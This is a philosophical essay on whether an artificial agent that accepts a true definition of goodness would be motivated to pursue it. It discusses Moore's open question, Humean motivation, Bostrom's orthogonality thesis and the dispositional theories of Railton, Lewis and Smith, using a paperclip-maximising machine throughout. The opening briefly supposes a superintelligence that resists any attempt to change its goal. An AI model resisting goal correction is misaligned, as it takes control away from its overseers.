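# Whether knowing a correct definition of good would motivate an artificial agent

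## Moore's open question, motivation and the orthogonality thesis

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that something is good and have no inclination at all to pursue it. The disagreement began as one about people, but it also applies to artificial agents, which are computer systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. It bears on whether a highly intelligent machine could have aims that people would regard as pointless or terrible. The usual example is making paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be better than people at ethics, so far as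 ethical questions have answers that reasoning and evidence can reach.

Suppose a machine built to make paperclips studies ethics and arrives at a true definition of goodness, "good = F", where F is a property that one can describe without moral words. The machine accepts the definition and can tell people which of their plans contain more F, and so which are better. Could it then go back to making paperclips, with no inclination to bring about any F itself?

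Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks a machine could give the best available answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring what it ought to do. But Dung also describes philosophers who would object that an agent wholly unmoved by what it calls "good" is not really judging anything to be good, however well it uses the word. If they are right, such a machine could still exist, but it would be wrong to say that it judges things to be good.

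### Moore's argument

An earlier difficulty is that a famous argument concludes that no definition of this sort can be right. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it into anything else. His method was to show that a proposed definition leaves a question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out two slightly different ways in which he did this. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". First, if the definition were correct, "Pleasure is good" would have the same content as "Pleasure is pleasure", which tells nobody anything, whereas a person who says that pleasure is good makes a claim others can dispute. Second, it would be a contradiction to call something pleasant but not good. A man who knew that he enjoyed watching a rival fail would then have nothing further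 to ask. But he can still ask whether the enjoyment was good, and people who understand English perfectly might give him different answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* gives "I know he is a bachelor but is he unmarried?" as an example of a closed question. Anyone who asks this in earnest doesn't understand the word "bachelor", because being unmarried is part of what it means. Moore held that no question of the form "it is F, but is it good?" is closed in this way, whether F is "pleasant", "what we desire to desire" or "highly evolved". Philosophers call this the open question argument.

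Moore's open question argument may well fail to refute definitions of good. Water is H2O, but chemists had to discover this by experiment, and a person who knows both words can ask without confusion whether a sample of H2O is water. An open question therefore shows at most that two concepts differ. Goodness might still be the property that a definition names, even though "good" and the definition differ in meaning. Among Moore's defenders, Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water has a gap in it, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and being H2O fills that gap. He thought goodness has no such gap. Philosophers are still far from a consensus after more than a century of discussion.

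We can ask whether a correct definition of good would motivate a machine before anyone has found one, by supposing that the machine accepts a true definition. This is a favourable case for those who hope that moral knowledge would improve the machine's behaviour, since the machine has made no mistake about what goodness is. Part of the question would remain even if Moore were right that good cannot be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Moore's followers can grant that all pleasant things are necessarily good, as long as they deny that being good and being pleasant are the same property. An agent could accept this, and we could still ask whether it would want pleasure.

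"Good = F" could be true because of what "good" means, as "bachelors are unmarried" is, or it could be true in the way that "water is H2O" is. In the second case, an agent could know a great deal about F, and even bring it about on a large scale, without ever thinking that F is good. The story therefore has the machine accept the definition, not merely know all about F.

Moore said little about motivation. He remarked in passing that we "hardly ever" think a thing good without having some attitude of will towards it, but he denied that this holds without exception. Moore's own argument therefore does not rule out the paperclip machine. Later philosophers, including Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton in 1992, explained the open question by a link between calling something good and being moved to act. In *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, Darwall (2025)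 traces the argument's force to normativity, by which he means that ethical claims bear on what someone has reason to do or feel. Being moved to do something is easily confused with having reason to do it, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

### Motives, reasons and desires

A motive is a state that inclines an agent to act, however weakly. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor, or finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce childhood obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. An honest Chancellor may act for that reason, while a corrupt one may introduce the tax because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction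 in obesity still counts in favour of the corrupt Chancellor's act, but it does not motivate her.

The paperclip machine might be in a similar position. If F is what goodness is, there may be a normative reason for the machine to promote F, and it may be making some kind of mistake when it does not. Proving this would not by itself stop the machine from making paperclips. To predict what the machine will do, we need to know its motives, and whether a true belief about goodness would be one of them or would produce one.

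The best-known argument that knowing a correct definition of good would not motivate an agent goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, written in the eighteenth century, he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". His example is a merchant adding up accounts. The arithmetic guides what the merchant does, but he does it only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Hume thought reasoning shows that one thing causes another, and that this discovery cannot matter to a person who is indifferent to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives a more modern example. Someone can judge that a certain antibiotic is the most effective cure for an infection without being moved to take it or avoid it. To take it, she needs something more, such as the belief that she has the infection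 and a desire to be rid of it.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, belief alone never moves an agent, and action always requires a desire as well. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) states the theory as two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and that no mental state is necessary for it beyond a desire and a belief about how to get what one desires. The second is that reasoning can change an agent's desires only if a desire is among the premises of the reasoning. The first claim alone would allow the machine to start out wanting only paperclips, reason from facts about goodness to a new desire for F, and then act on that desire. Under the second claim, any desire the machine reaches by reasoning has to start from one it already had. A desire for paperclips can lead by reasoning to a desire for steel wire, but it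 is hard to see how it could lead to a desire for F unless F happened to be useful for making paperclips.

If the Humean theory is true of the machine, and if accepting "good = F" is only a belief, the definition motivates the machine no more than the fact about the antibiotic motivates a healthy person. The machine would also need a desire that the belief could engage. Hume thought that people have such a desire. He lists "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such" among the calm desires, which people easily mistake for reason because they cause so little commotion. An agent with that appetite could be motivated by learning that goodness is F, but nothing in the story gives the machine such an appetite.

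The Humean theory of motivation is perhaps still the majority view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but prominent philosophers including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon reject it. Some opponents hold that the belief that an act is right can move a person directly. Others hold that the belief first produces a desire, which then moves the person. It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to machines. Some Humeans take it to be a conceptual truth about action, so that it covers every possible agent. Sinhababu defends it only as a truth about what human beings are psychologically capable of, and doubts that it is a necessary truth. Even if this more modest version is correct, it leaves open the possibility of an artificial agent whose moral beliefs move it without the help of a desire.

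### The orthogonality thesis

The paperclip machine is famous mostly because of a claim about intelligence called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, every point, or nearly every point, would stand for a possible agent.

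A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The paperclip machine would seek wire, electricity and probably money, but only as means to making paperclips. In Bostrom's other examples, an artificial intelligence might have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are. It does not include wisdom about which ends deserve pursuit.

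The thesis is weaker than it may sound because it holds only "in principle". Bostrom means what is logically possible, and he allows exceptions even there. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold very complex motivations, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. The thesis also does not predict which goals the machines people build will have.

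Bostrom raises an objection to the orthogonality thesis that involves beliefs about what is good. Enough intelligence might bring such beliefs with it, and they might necessarily produce motives. In that case, a very intelligent agent could not have just any final goal. The Humean theory blocks the objection because it denies that beliefs necessarily produce motives. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory, though exactly how much it does assume is a separate question. A machine that accepts "good = F" and carries on as before is the clearest example of what the objection rules out.

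### From the definition to the pursuit of F

The objection succeeds only if knowing a definition leads the machine to change what it does. That takes six steps, and if any one fails, the machine may go on making paperclips.

1. The definition is true, so that goodness really is F. The story of the machine grants this.

2. The agent accepts the definition. It has to hold that goodness is F, and not merely have the sentence stored somewhere or produce it on request.

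3. Accepting the definition is a moral judgement, meaning the state of mind of someone who sincerely holds that something is good, right or wrong. This is less obvious than it looks. A historian can report correctly that some sect counted fasting as good without holding that fasting is good, and the machine's grasp of "good" might be of that detached kind.

4. The judgement motivates. Anyone who thinks that moral judgements are ordinary beliefs, and who accepts the Humean theory, will say that it does so only with the help of a desire that the agent already has.

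5. The motive attaches to F. An agent might be moved by the thought of doing good and yet be left cold by F, even after agreeing that they are the same thing.

6. The motive is strong enough to govern what the agent does. J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that whoever knows the Form of the Good will pursue it against every contrary inclination. Philosophers today, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, reject that idea apparently without exception, and most of their theories of moral motivation leave its strength unspecified. A machine with a faint wish for F and an overwhelming one for paperclips would have passed every earlier step, and it would still make paperclips.

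## Why Darwall, Gibbard and Railton tie the open question to motivation

In *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, Nuccetelli and Seay say philosophers agree that Moore's argument fails against at least some attempts to identify goodness with a natural property, the kind that science and everyday observation deal with. Yet many people who know this still find Moore's question open. In their survey *Toward fin de siecle ethics*, Darwall, Gibbard and Railton (1992) tried to explain this by connecting the open question with motivation.

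Darwall, Gibbard and Railton began by granting the standard objections to Moore. Besides the example of water, these include William Frankena's 1939 complaint that Moore begged the question. According to Shackel (2021), in *Constructing a Moorean ‘open question’ argument*, Frankena's point was that nobody can call it a fallacy to define good without first knowing that good is indefinable, which Moore had to prove. Another objection is the paradox of analysis. If every correct definition were obvious, none could teach anyone anything, but some do. A child who can pick out circles may have to think before agreeing that all the points on a circle lie at the same distance from its centre, and until then the child can sensibly question the definition even though it is correct.

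The child's question closes once she has thought the definition through, but questions about definitions of "good" don't seem to close this way. Someone who understands the proposal that "good" means "pleasant" will usually find it as questionable the next day as when she first heard it. Shackel allows that some naturalists (philosophers who hold that goodness is a natural property) say the question does close for them. But it stays open for enough people, and for enough definitions, that its openness needs explaining.

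### The clear-headed beings

Darwall, Gibbard and Railton suggested that the concept of good is linked to the guidance of action. When we ask whether pleasure is really good, we are asking something like whether we ought to devote ourselves to bringing it about. They also suggested that, for any natural property, we seem able to imagine clear-headed beings who know that something has the property but find no reason or motive to act in that fact.

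Suppose F is pleasure. We can imagine a being that knows exactly what pleasure is, knows that pulling a lever will give a thousand people a pleasant afternoon, and has made no mistake in its reasoning. It does not pull the lever, because it does not see their pleasure as a reason to and has no inclination to. Such a being is just as easy to imagine if F is health or the survival of the species. But we cannot in the same way imagine a clear-headed being who knows that a man has never married and wonders whether he is a bachelor.

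On this account, being F does not guarantee any link to action, so people can always ask whether something that is F is good. Even if every human found pleasure compelling, we could still imagine beings who did not, so pleasure would still have no guaranteed link to action.

### The argument in steps

Darwall, Gibbard and Railton make the suggestion briefly in their article and do not set it out as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed as follows.

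1. Observation: for each natural property F that philosophers have proposed, people who understand the proposal can still sensibly ask whether what is F is good.

2. Observation: for any natural property F, we seem able to imagine clear-headed beings who know that something is F and find in this no reason or motive to act.

3. Explanation: it is part of the concept of good that whoever judges something to be good finds in this some reason or motive to act.

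4. Explanation: the question about F stays open because judging that something is F does not bring a link to action with it, whereas judging that it is good does.

5. Comparison: this accounts for the openness of the question better than the alternatives do.

6. Conclusion: "good" probably does not mean the same as any description of a natural property.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from a rash to measles, so its conclusion could be false even if the two observations are true. A better explanation of the same observations would defeat the argument.

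Another possible explanation is that one definition of good is right but nobody has found it yet. All the others would then leave the question open because they are wrong, and action would have nothing to do with it. The imagined beings help to answer this, because we seem able to imagine indifference to any natural property, including those nobody has yet proposed. Such imagining may be unreliable, since people once found it easy to imagine that water was an element. But the conclusion here is about what a word means, and what competent speakers can imagine is better evidence about meaning. Vasilionytė (2012), in *The Open Question Argument and the Possibility of Reductionism*, quotes Stephen Ball making much the same point, that what people think they can imagine may be useful for testing theories of meaning even if it is useless for testing theories of metaphysics.

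Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have defended another alternative, that the correct analysis of a moral word may be so complicated that competent speakers fail to recognise it. A question can then look open when it is really closed. Nuccetelli and Seay reply by asking a speaker to compare what she means by "right" with what she means by "maximizes pleasure". People normally know what they mean without investigating, so if the two seem different to her, she has some reason to doubt that they are the same. She could still be wrong, and Nuccetelli and Seay offer their argument as a case for doubt, not a refutation; the 1992 argument can hardly establish more than that.

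One can also accept the conclusion without the claim about action. Strandberg (2004), in *In Defence of the Open Question Argument*, holds that people respond to Moore's questions as they do because moral terms have no correct analysis in non-moral terms. This could be true even if no thought about goodness had ever moved anyone to act. Darwall and colleagues also propose a reason why the analyses fail, and only that proposal bears on what an artificial agent would do.

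The proposal depends on the link to action being part of the concept of good. Many people feel some alarm when they recognise a spider, but we can easily imagine clear-headed beings who know that an animal has eight legs and spins webs and who feel no alarm. Nobody would conclude that "spider" means something more than a certain kind of animal, because spiders only happen to cause alarm in many people. If most people likewise merely happened to want what they called good, the existence of beings indifferent to F would show only that they differ from us, not that "good" means something other than F.

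Even if the link to motivation is part of the concept, the conclusion applies only to definitions meant to give the meaning of "good". The machine's definition could still be true in the way "water is H2O" is. The argument is also less clearly effective against definitions that mention what someone would want.

### "Reason or motive"

The phrase "reason or motive" combines two different things. The corrupt Chancellor has a good reason for her tax and may even recognise it, but it doesn't motivate her. The 1992 argument is quite different depending on whether it is about reasons or motives.

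If we read "motive" throughout, the observation about imaginary beings is very plausible, since we can easily imagine someone who knows all about pleasure and doesn't care about it. The claim about the concept of good is much more controversial. It becomes a form of internalism, the view that whoever makes a moral judgement is motivated to act on it, either always or under certain conditions. Moore would have rejected the strongest form, since he thought there were rare exceptions.

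If we read "reason" throughout, few people would deny the claim about the concept of good, which is that calling something good has to do with there being reason to want it or to bring it about. We can still imagine the being, which now knows that the lever will produce pleasure but doesn't regard this as a reason to pull it. It may be terribly mistaken about what matters, but it need not misunderstand the word "pleasure". However, the argument now explains less. If a clear-headed being can doubt that there is any reason to promote F, then "Is there reason to promote F?" is itself an open question. We have moved the openness from the word "good" to the word "reason" without explaining why no description of F closes the question.

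Combining the more plausible half of each version would be a mistake. If a being is unmoved by F, and good things are things there is reason to promote, we still can't conclude anything about whether "good" means F, because the being may be ignoring a reason, as the Chancellor does.

### Frankena and Darwall on normativity

Darwall later argued at length for the version about reasons in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value* (2003). He agrees with Moore that we should find the open question compelling, but thinks this is only because we take claims about goodness to be normative. He takes the idea from Frankena, who wrote in 1942 that ethical judgements seem irreducible because they seem to be "saying of some agent that he ought to do something". An account of what is pleasant, or of what has evolved furthest, doesn't seem to imply that anyone ought to do anything.

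Moore's own writing gives some support for this. He explained "intrinsically good" as what "ought to exist for its own sake". He also mocked the idea that moralists who define good as pleasant might only be recording how people use a word. He thought such moralists are always anxious to persuade us that we really ought to do what they call good, and that it would be absurd for them to beg us to act in some way because "good" is the usual word for it. Darwall concludes that Moore was relying on the normativity of goodness, though *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics* adds that Moore denied it.

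Darwall also turns the open question against one of Moore's own definitions. Moore held that calling an act our duty just means that the world will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. But a woman might know that the world would be slightly better if she broke a promise to a friend, and still sensibly ask whether she ought to keep it. "Better" is already a moral word, so the gap here cannot be between moral words and natural ones. She has yet to decide what she ought to do, and Frankena and Darwall think this question keeps definitions of good open as well.

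Darwall thinks the open question reveals a difference between belief and action. Nobody who understands what belief is can ask whether a claim's truth matters to whether they should believe it. Action seems to have no such built-in aim, because for any goal we can describe without normative words, it makes sense to ask whether we should pursue it. Darwall connects this with Kant's idea that a free agent's will is a law to itself, but someone who rejects Kant's view of agency can still accept the contrast. The point applies to making paperclips as much as to pursuing pleasure, since a clear-headed agent could ask whether it should go on making them.

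A related argument relies on reasons rather than motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* sets it out separately from the open question argument and, following Bertrand Russell, calls it the barren tautology argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasant things are good" would be a tautology, as empty as "pleasant things are pleasant". An empty statement gives nobody a reason to do anything. So if "pleasant things are good" does give people a reason to promote pleasure, "good" cannot mean "pleasant". A defender of the definition could reply that the reason comes from the pleasure, not the statement. The fact that a holiday would be pleasant may be a good reason to take it, even if "pleasant things are good" is empty.

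Frankena and Darwall think the question is open because calling something good claims that somebody has reason to do or want something. Their account doesn't predict what anyone who accepts that claim will do, so it is not refuted if the paperclip machine agrees that there is excellent reason to promote F and then goes back to making paperclips.

### From normativity back to motivation

Darwall does think that normativity leads back to motivation, but by a further step. We ask what we ought to do when we are making up our minds. If an agent settles what to do by concluding that it ought to do a certain thing, it is attractive to say that the agent must then be moved to do it, unless something interferes. This is another form of internalism, about judgements of what one ought to do.

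We can doubt this step at two points when we apply it to the machine. First, the machine has concluded that F is good, but not yet that it ought to produce some F. Darwall himself argues against Moore that a judgement about which states of the world should exist is not an answer to an agent's question about what to do. Second, even an agent that has concluded what it ought to do may not have decided what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing the first leaves the second open.

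The link between judgement and motivation also explains why Darwall, Gibbard and Railton called noncognitivism the "real beneficiary" of Moore's argument. Noncognitivists hold that a moral judgement is something like a desire, a recommendation or a decision, not a belief about how things are. Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, who developed such views in the mid-twentieth century, both cited Moore as a major source. Their argument relies on two separate claims that some summaries treat as one. Internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves, and the Humean theory of motivation is the claim that beliefs cannot. Neither implies the other, and many philosophers accept only one. Someone who accepts both has a good argument that moral judgements are not ordinary beliefs.

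If noncognitivists are right, a machine that has learned only facts has not judged anything to be good. To judge that F is good, it would also need an attitude in favour of F, or of good things generally. An engineer could not detect that attitude by checking whether the machine's beliefs were accurate.

### Doubts about whether Moore meant any of this

Shackel thinks Moore's argument doesn't depend on motives, reasons, or even a question being open. The expression "open question" does not appear in the section of *Principia Ethica* where Moore gives the argument. It appears in the next section, in a remark about people who cut a discussion short. Darwall similarly observes that what Moore wrote is closer to a "different question" argument.

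In Shackel's reconstruction, Moore tests the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire" by comparing two thoughts. We first ask whether it is good to desire to desire some thing, A. We understand the question, which shows that we have a real thought in mind and are not just running through words. Shackel calls this the real thought move. If the proposal were right, this thought would be the same as the thought of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, but we notice that the first is much less complicated. The thoughts differ only in that one contains "good" where the other contains "what we desire to desire", so those two parts must differ in meaning. Shackel extends the argument to simple candidates such as "pleasant" by asking whether wondering if something is good feels the same as wondering if it is pleasant.

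Thomas Baldwin objected that people are as fallible about their own thoughts as about their physical surroundings. Shackel answers that the argument doesn't require infallibility, only that we can sometimes notice a plain difference between two familiar thoughts. This seems reasonable, though two different thoughts may still be about one property, as the example of water suggests. Shackel replies that goodness may not work as water does, but he doesn't claim to have settled this. He presents his account as a reconstruction that he thinks Moore could have accepted, and doesn't claim to have established what Moore meant.

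If Shackel is right, the 1992 argument loses some of its support. A machine that cared only about paperclips could compare the thought that something is good with the thought that it is pleasant, and notice that they differ, without being inclined towards either. Its noticing the difference would therefore not be evidence that judging things good involves being moved. But Shackel's comparison does not explain why the thoughts differ, whereas the link to action would. A defender of Darwall, Gibbard and Railton could accept everything Shackel finds by comparing thoughts and use the link to explain it.

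### The imagined beings and the paperclip machine

Darwall, Gibbard and Railton agreed on this explanation of the open question but disagreed about what moral judgements are. Gibbard is an expressivist who develops the noncognitivist idea that moral judgements express attitudes. Railton is a naturalist who identifies goodness with a complicated natural property. Darwall thinks that ethical claims rest on norms that guide free and rational agents. Each can use the explanation in his own way. Gibbard can say that no description of F is enough because judging F good is more than describing it. Railton can treat the link to action as something a good definition must account for, and Vasilionytė reports that Connie Rosati counts him, along with David Lewis and others, among naturalists who accept that challenge. So their agreement doesn't favour one theory of moral judgement over its rivals, and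 the link between goodness and action does not by itself rule out a true definition.

The beings they asked readers to imagine closely resemble the paperclip machine. A computer system that knew a great deal about pleasure, reasoned without error, and did nothing to promote pleasure would be a real example of one, and would support the observation that knowing something to be F can leave an agent unmoved. But the imagined beings know only that something is F, while the machine in our story has also accepted that F is what goodness is. The 1992 argument gives no reason to think that an agent could accept this and remain unmoved. If we read it as an argument about motives, it assumes the opposite, because it explains the open question by supposing that judging a thing good brings a motive with it and judging it F does not.

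We can test that assumption by repeating the thought experiment with "good" in place of F, asking whether we can imagine a clear-headed being who judges that pulling the lever would be good but is not at all motivated by this to pull it. If we can, then goodness guarantees motivation no more than pleasure does, and the lack of a guarantee cannot be what makes "good" differ from every natural description. The version of the argument about motives would then fail, though the version about reasons could survive. If we cannot, then a machine with no motive to pursue F has not really judged F to be good, however accurately it can say which things are F.

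## Definitions of good that mention what someone would want

We can easily imagine a being that is indifferent to pleasure or health, because neither has to be connected to what it wants. Some philosophers have therefore included wants in F itself. If goodness is defined by what someone wants or would want, a being that knows a thing is good also knows something about motives, possibly its own.

The simplest definition of this kind makes "good" mean whatever the speaker desires. Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, notes that many readers attribute it to Thomas Hobbes, though whether he meant it is controversial. If this definition were right, nobody could judge a thing good without wanting it. But people often want something and wonder whether it is good, as a smoker may wonder about the next cigarette. Later definitions therefore mention what people would want in better conditions,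 not what they want now.

### Railton, Lewis and Smith

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argues that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to seek it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus may want something quite different for himself, but if he were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want himself to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

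This defines what is good for somebody, which Railton distinguishes from what is morally right. Roughly, an act is morally right if it is rational from an impartial point of view that takes into account the interests of everyone it may affect.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing a thing to mean desiring to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. His ideal condition was the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so someone wondering about life in a monastery would have to imagine the cold mornings and the quarrels as thoroughly as the singing. Lewis called his theory internalist because it makes a conceptual connection between value and motivation, but the connection is conditional. A person will desire what is valuable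 if she is one of the "we" in the definition, has imagined the thing fully, and desires what she desires to desire.

Michael Smith gave another definition in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and restated it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). On this definition, a state of the world is desirable if everyone would want it for its own sake once their desires, and their beliefs about how to satisfy them, were beyond reasoned criticism. Such people would have no false beliefs about means and would know everything relevant. Their desires would be general in form and would form a coherent, unified set. Like Lonnie-Plus, a fully rational self acts as an adviser rather than an example to follow. A perfectly rational man might choose an apple over a chocolate without effort, but he might advise his actual self to eat the chocolate if resisting it would cause that self a good deal of pain.

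Unlike Railton and Lewis, Smith requires that every fully rational agent would want the same thing. Giving each definition to the paperclip machine shows why he added this requirement.

### If the wants are the machine's own

If the machine takes Lonnie's place in Railton's example, its fully informed version knows everything about metals, factories, markets and the machine itself. That version might want the actual machine to stop wanting a certain brittle alloy, or to deal honestly with its suppliers if honesty leads to more paperclips. But it could have all this information without gaining a new final goal. What is good for the machine, on Railton's definition, may well be paperclips and whatever helps to make them.

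The link to motivation is then very close, but it isn't a logical guarantee. Lonnie might learn what Lonnie-Plus would advise and still crave milk. Railton thinks that a person who was vividly convinced of this would feel that it counted against acting on the craving, but he allows that this response may be "merely psychological" and not something that reason requires. The paperclip machine hardly needs such a response, because advice about getting more paperclips appeals to a desire it already has.

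Full information may not change the machine's final goal. Railton observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, and he suggests that fixing all of someone's beliefs might go a long way towards fixing what they want. But the people he has in mind share much more than beliefs. When Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, he feels better, and after a few such trips he develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton expects this sort of learning to work fairly well in humans because evolution has made many of the things they need feel good. If only paperclips have a comparable effect on the machine, experience will not teach it to want anything else.

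Railton could accept that paperclips are good for the machine. He grants that some people may, by their constitution, need rather unappetising things to flourish, and he thinks it would be wishful thinking to rule this out by definition. He could add that it would still be morally wrong for the machine to melt down somebody's car to make them. But moral rightness, as he defines it, depends on everybody's interests, so the machine's own wants no longer guarantee that knowing what is right would motivate it.

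### If the wants are those of human beings

Suppose instead that the "we" in Lewis's definition means human beings. F will then include the things people care about most when they have imagined them properly, probably including friendship and health, and certainly not endless paperclips. The machine could learn to predict, better than we can, what each of us would value after imagining it fully. But this definition connects value with human motives, not with the machine's.

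Railton describes a human being in much the same position, Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks promises and steals whenever it suits him. The knave knows what justice is and can tell just institutions from those that only look just, which helps him in his schemes. He can admit that his attitude is unjust and add "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding his own admission. Railton accepts that his theory does not give every rational agent a reason to act morally regardless of what the agent wants, though he denies that anyone can escape a moral duty by having knavish desires. He would have us change social arrangements so that moral conduct more often serves people's actual ends, rather than try to prove that morality is rational for everybody. With a machine, we could also try to give it different ends.

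In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith uses a similar example from Philippa Foot, the rule of etiquette that one should answer a letter written in the third person in the third person. A man can know this rule and not care about it. Smith calls this recognising a norm without embracing it, and a machine that accepted the human version of Lewis's definition might do the same with goodness.

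The machine might also accept Lewis's wording but take "we" to mean machines like itself. It would then count paperclips as good. Its claim that paperclips are good would no longer contradict our claim that they aren't, because it would be talking about what it would value and we would be talking about what we would value. Such a machine would have learned a different concept with the same name, rather than discovering what we call goodness and rejecting it.

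### If the wants are those of every rational agent

Smith's requirement would solve both problems. If all fully rational agents would want the same things done, the machine could not dismiss F as a human taste, because it would want F too if it were fully rational. And F could turn out to be paperclips only if we would also want paperclips if we were fully rational. Smith adds that it is irrational not to want something you believe you would want if you were fully rational. But all this helps very little if rational agents would still want different things.

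Part of Smith's case for convergence comes from how people argue. Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, explains it with an example from Smith's *The Moral Problem*. A woman says she has a reason to take a holiday. Smith thinks a person in her circumstances, with her tastes, would have no such reason. They seem to disagree. If a reason were only whatever fits the desires each person starts with, they might both be right without really disagreeing, like two people from different cultures, one of whom calls a behaviour polite and the other rude. Smith concludes that our concept of a reason presupposes that fully rational people would agree.

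A concept can presuppose something false, so Smith also needed grounds for expecting agreement. He held that people can not only find ways to satisfy their desires but also try to justify the whole set, and in doing so acquire some basic desires and lose others. For instance, a man who wants to help the hungry children on his own street may look for a more general desire behind this one and find that he cannot justify leaving out the children on the next street. Smith expected such arguments to improve as the influence of religion declined and people became better at critical thinking. People's beliefs about what is desirable would then grow more alike, and so would their desires, because it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not to desire it. He thought perfect reasoners would end up with the same beliefs and desires.

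### Doubts about convergence

Agreement among all actual people would not be enough. Smith imagines that everyone in the world wants only as much pleasure as possible. This agreement would still be an accident, because the inhabitants of another possible world might all want something else, and what is good would then differ between the two worlds. Smith's claim requires the desires of all possible beings to converge, provided those desires are beyond reasoned criticism. If a paperclip machine could have such desires, the claim would be false even if nobody ever built one.

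The machine's desires have no obvious flaw. They are unified, since it has one final goal and wants everything else as a means to that goal. The goal is also quite general, as it doesn't favour any particular paperclip or factory. Smith accepts that people can want very different things without any failure of generality, coherence or unity. Something else would have to produce the agreement, and in *The Moral Problem* moral argument was supposed to do so.

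Smith now thinks that his argument for this failed. He explains why by imagining two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, playfully named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his principles fit his judgements about particular cases as well as he can, taking account of everything the other says. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much good as possible in total. Shcanlon ends up thinking that we should treat people according to principles we can justify to each of them. Each is satisfied with his reasons for rejecting the other's premises. To know which of them, if either, is an ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises were credible. Defining credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable would be circular, because that truth was supposed to be whatever ideal reasoners would agree on. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to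 avoid the circle by excluding people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he never managed to define these faults without assuming which desires were the right ones.

The difficulty is worse when the starting points are further apart than Shinger's and Shcanlon's. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) points out that someone may start out confident in moral judgements that most of us would find abhorrent, and may still hold them after making all their views coherent. A paperclip machine might start with no moral judgements.

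Howard doubts whether it is clear what rational agents are supposed to converge on. Two runners who both want to win a race seem to want the same thing, but each wants a different person to win. If full rationality left them with the same desire in this sense, they would still be opponents. If they must instead converge on the same outcome, perhaps that the better runner wins, it is difficult to keep reasons that belong to one person in particular, such as a father's reason to save his own drowning child before two strangers. *The Moral Problem* accepts such reasons, and Howard thinks they are in tension with its claim that what is desirable is the same for everyone.

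The disagreement goes back to what "fully rational" means. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in their *Introduction* to a collection on practical reason, report that philosophers of different schools accept that a reason is something that would move a person who thought rationally and knew the facts. Followers of Hume usually add that what would move her under those conditions depends on what moves her now. If that is right, two agents who start with different final goals can both be fully rational and still differ in what moves them. Followers of Kant think that some reasons apply to every free rational agent, whatever she wants. Smith's definition needs something like the Kantian view to be true.

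Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle whether fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, because Smith's full rationality requires more than intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Even if there could be a brilliant machine whose goal was to make paperclips, convergence might still hold, provided the machine's desires were open to some criticism that intelligence alone would not lead it to notice. Anyone who defends convergence this way would have to say what that criticism is.

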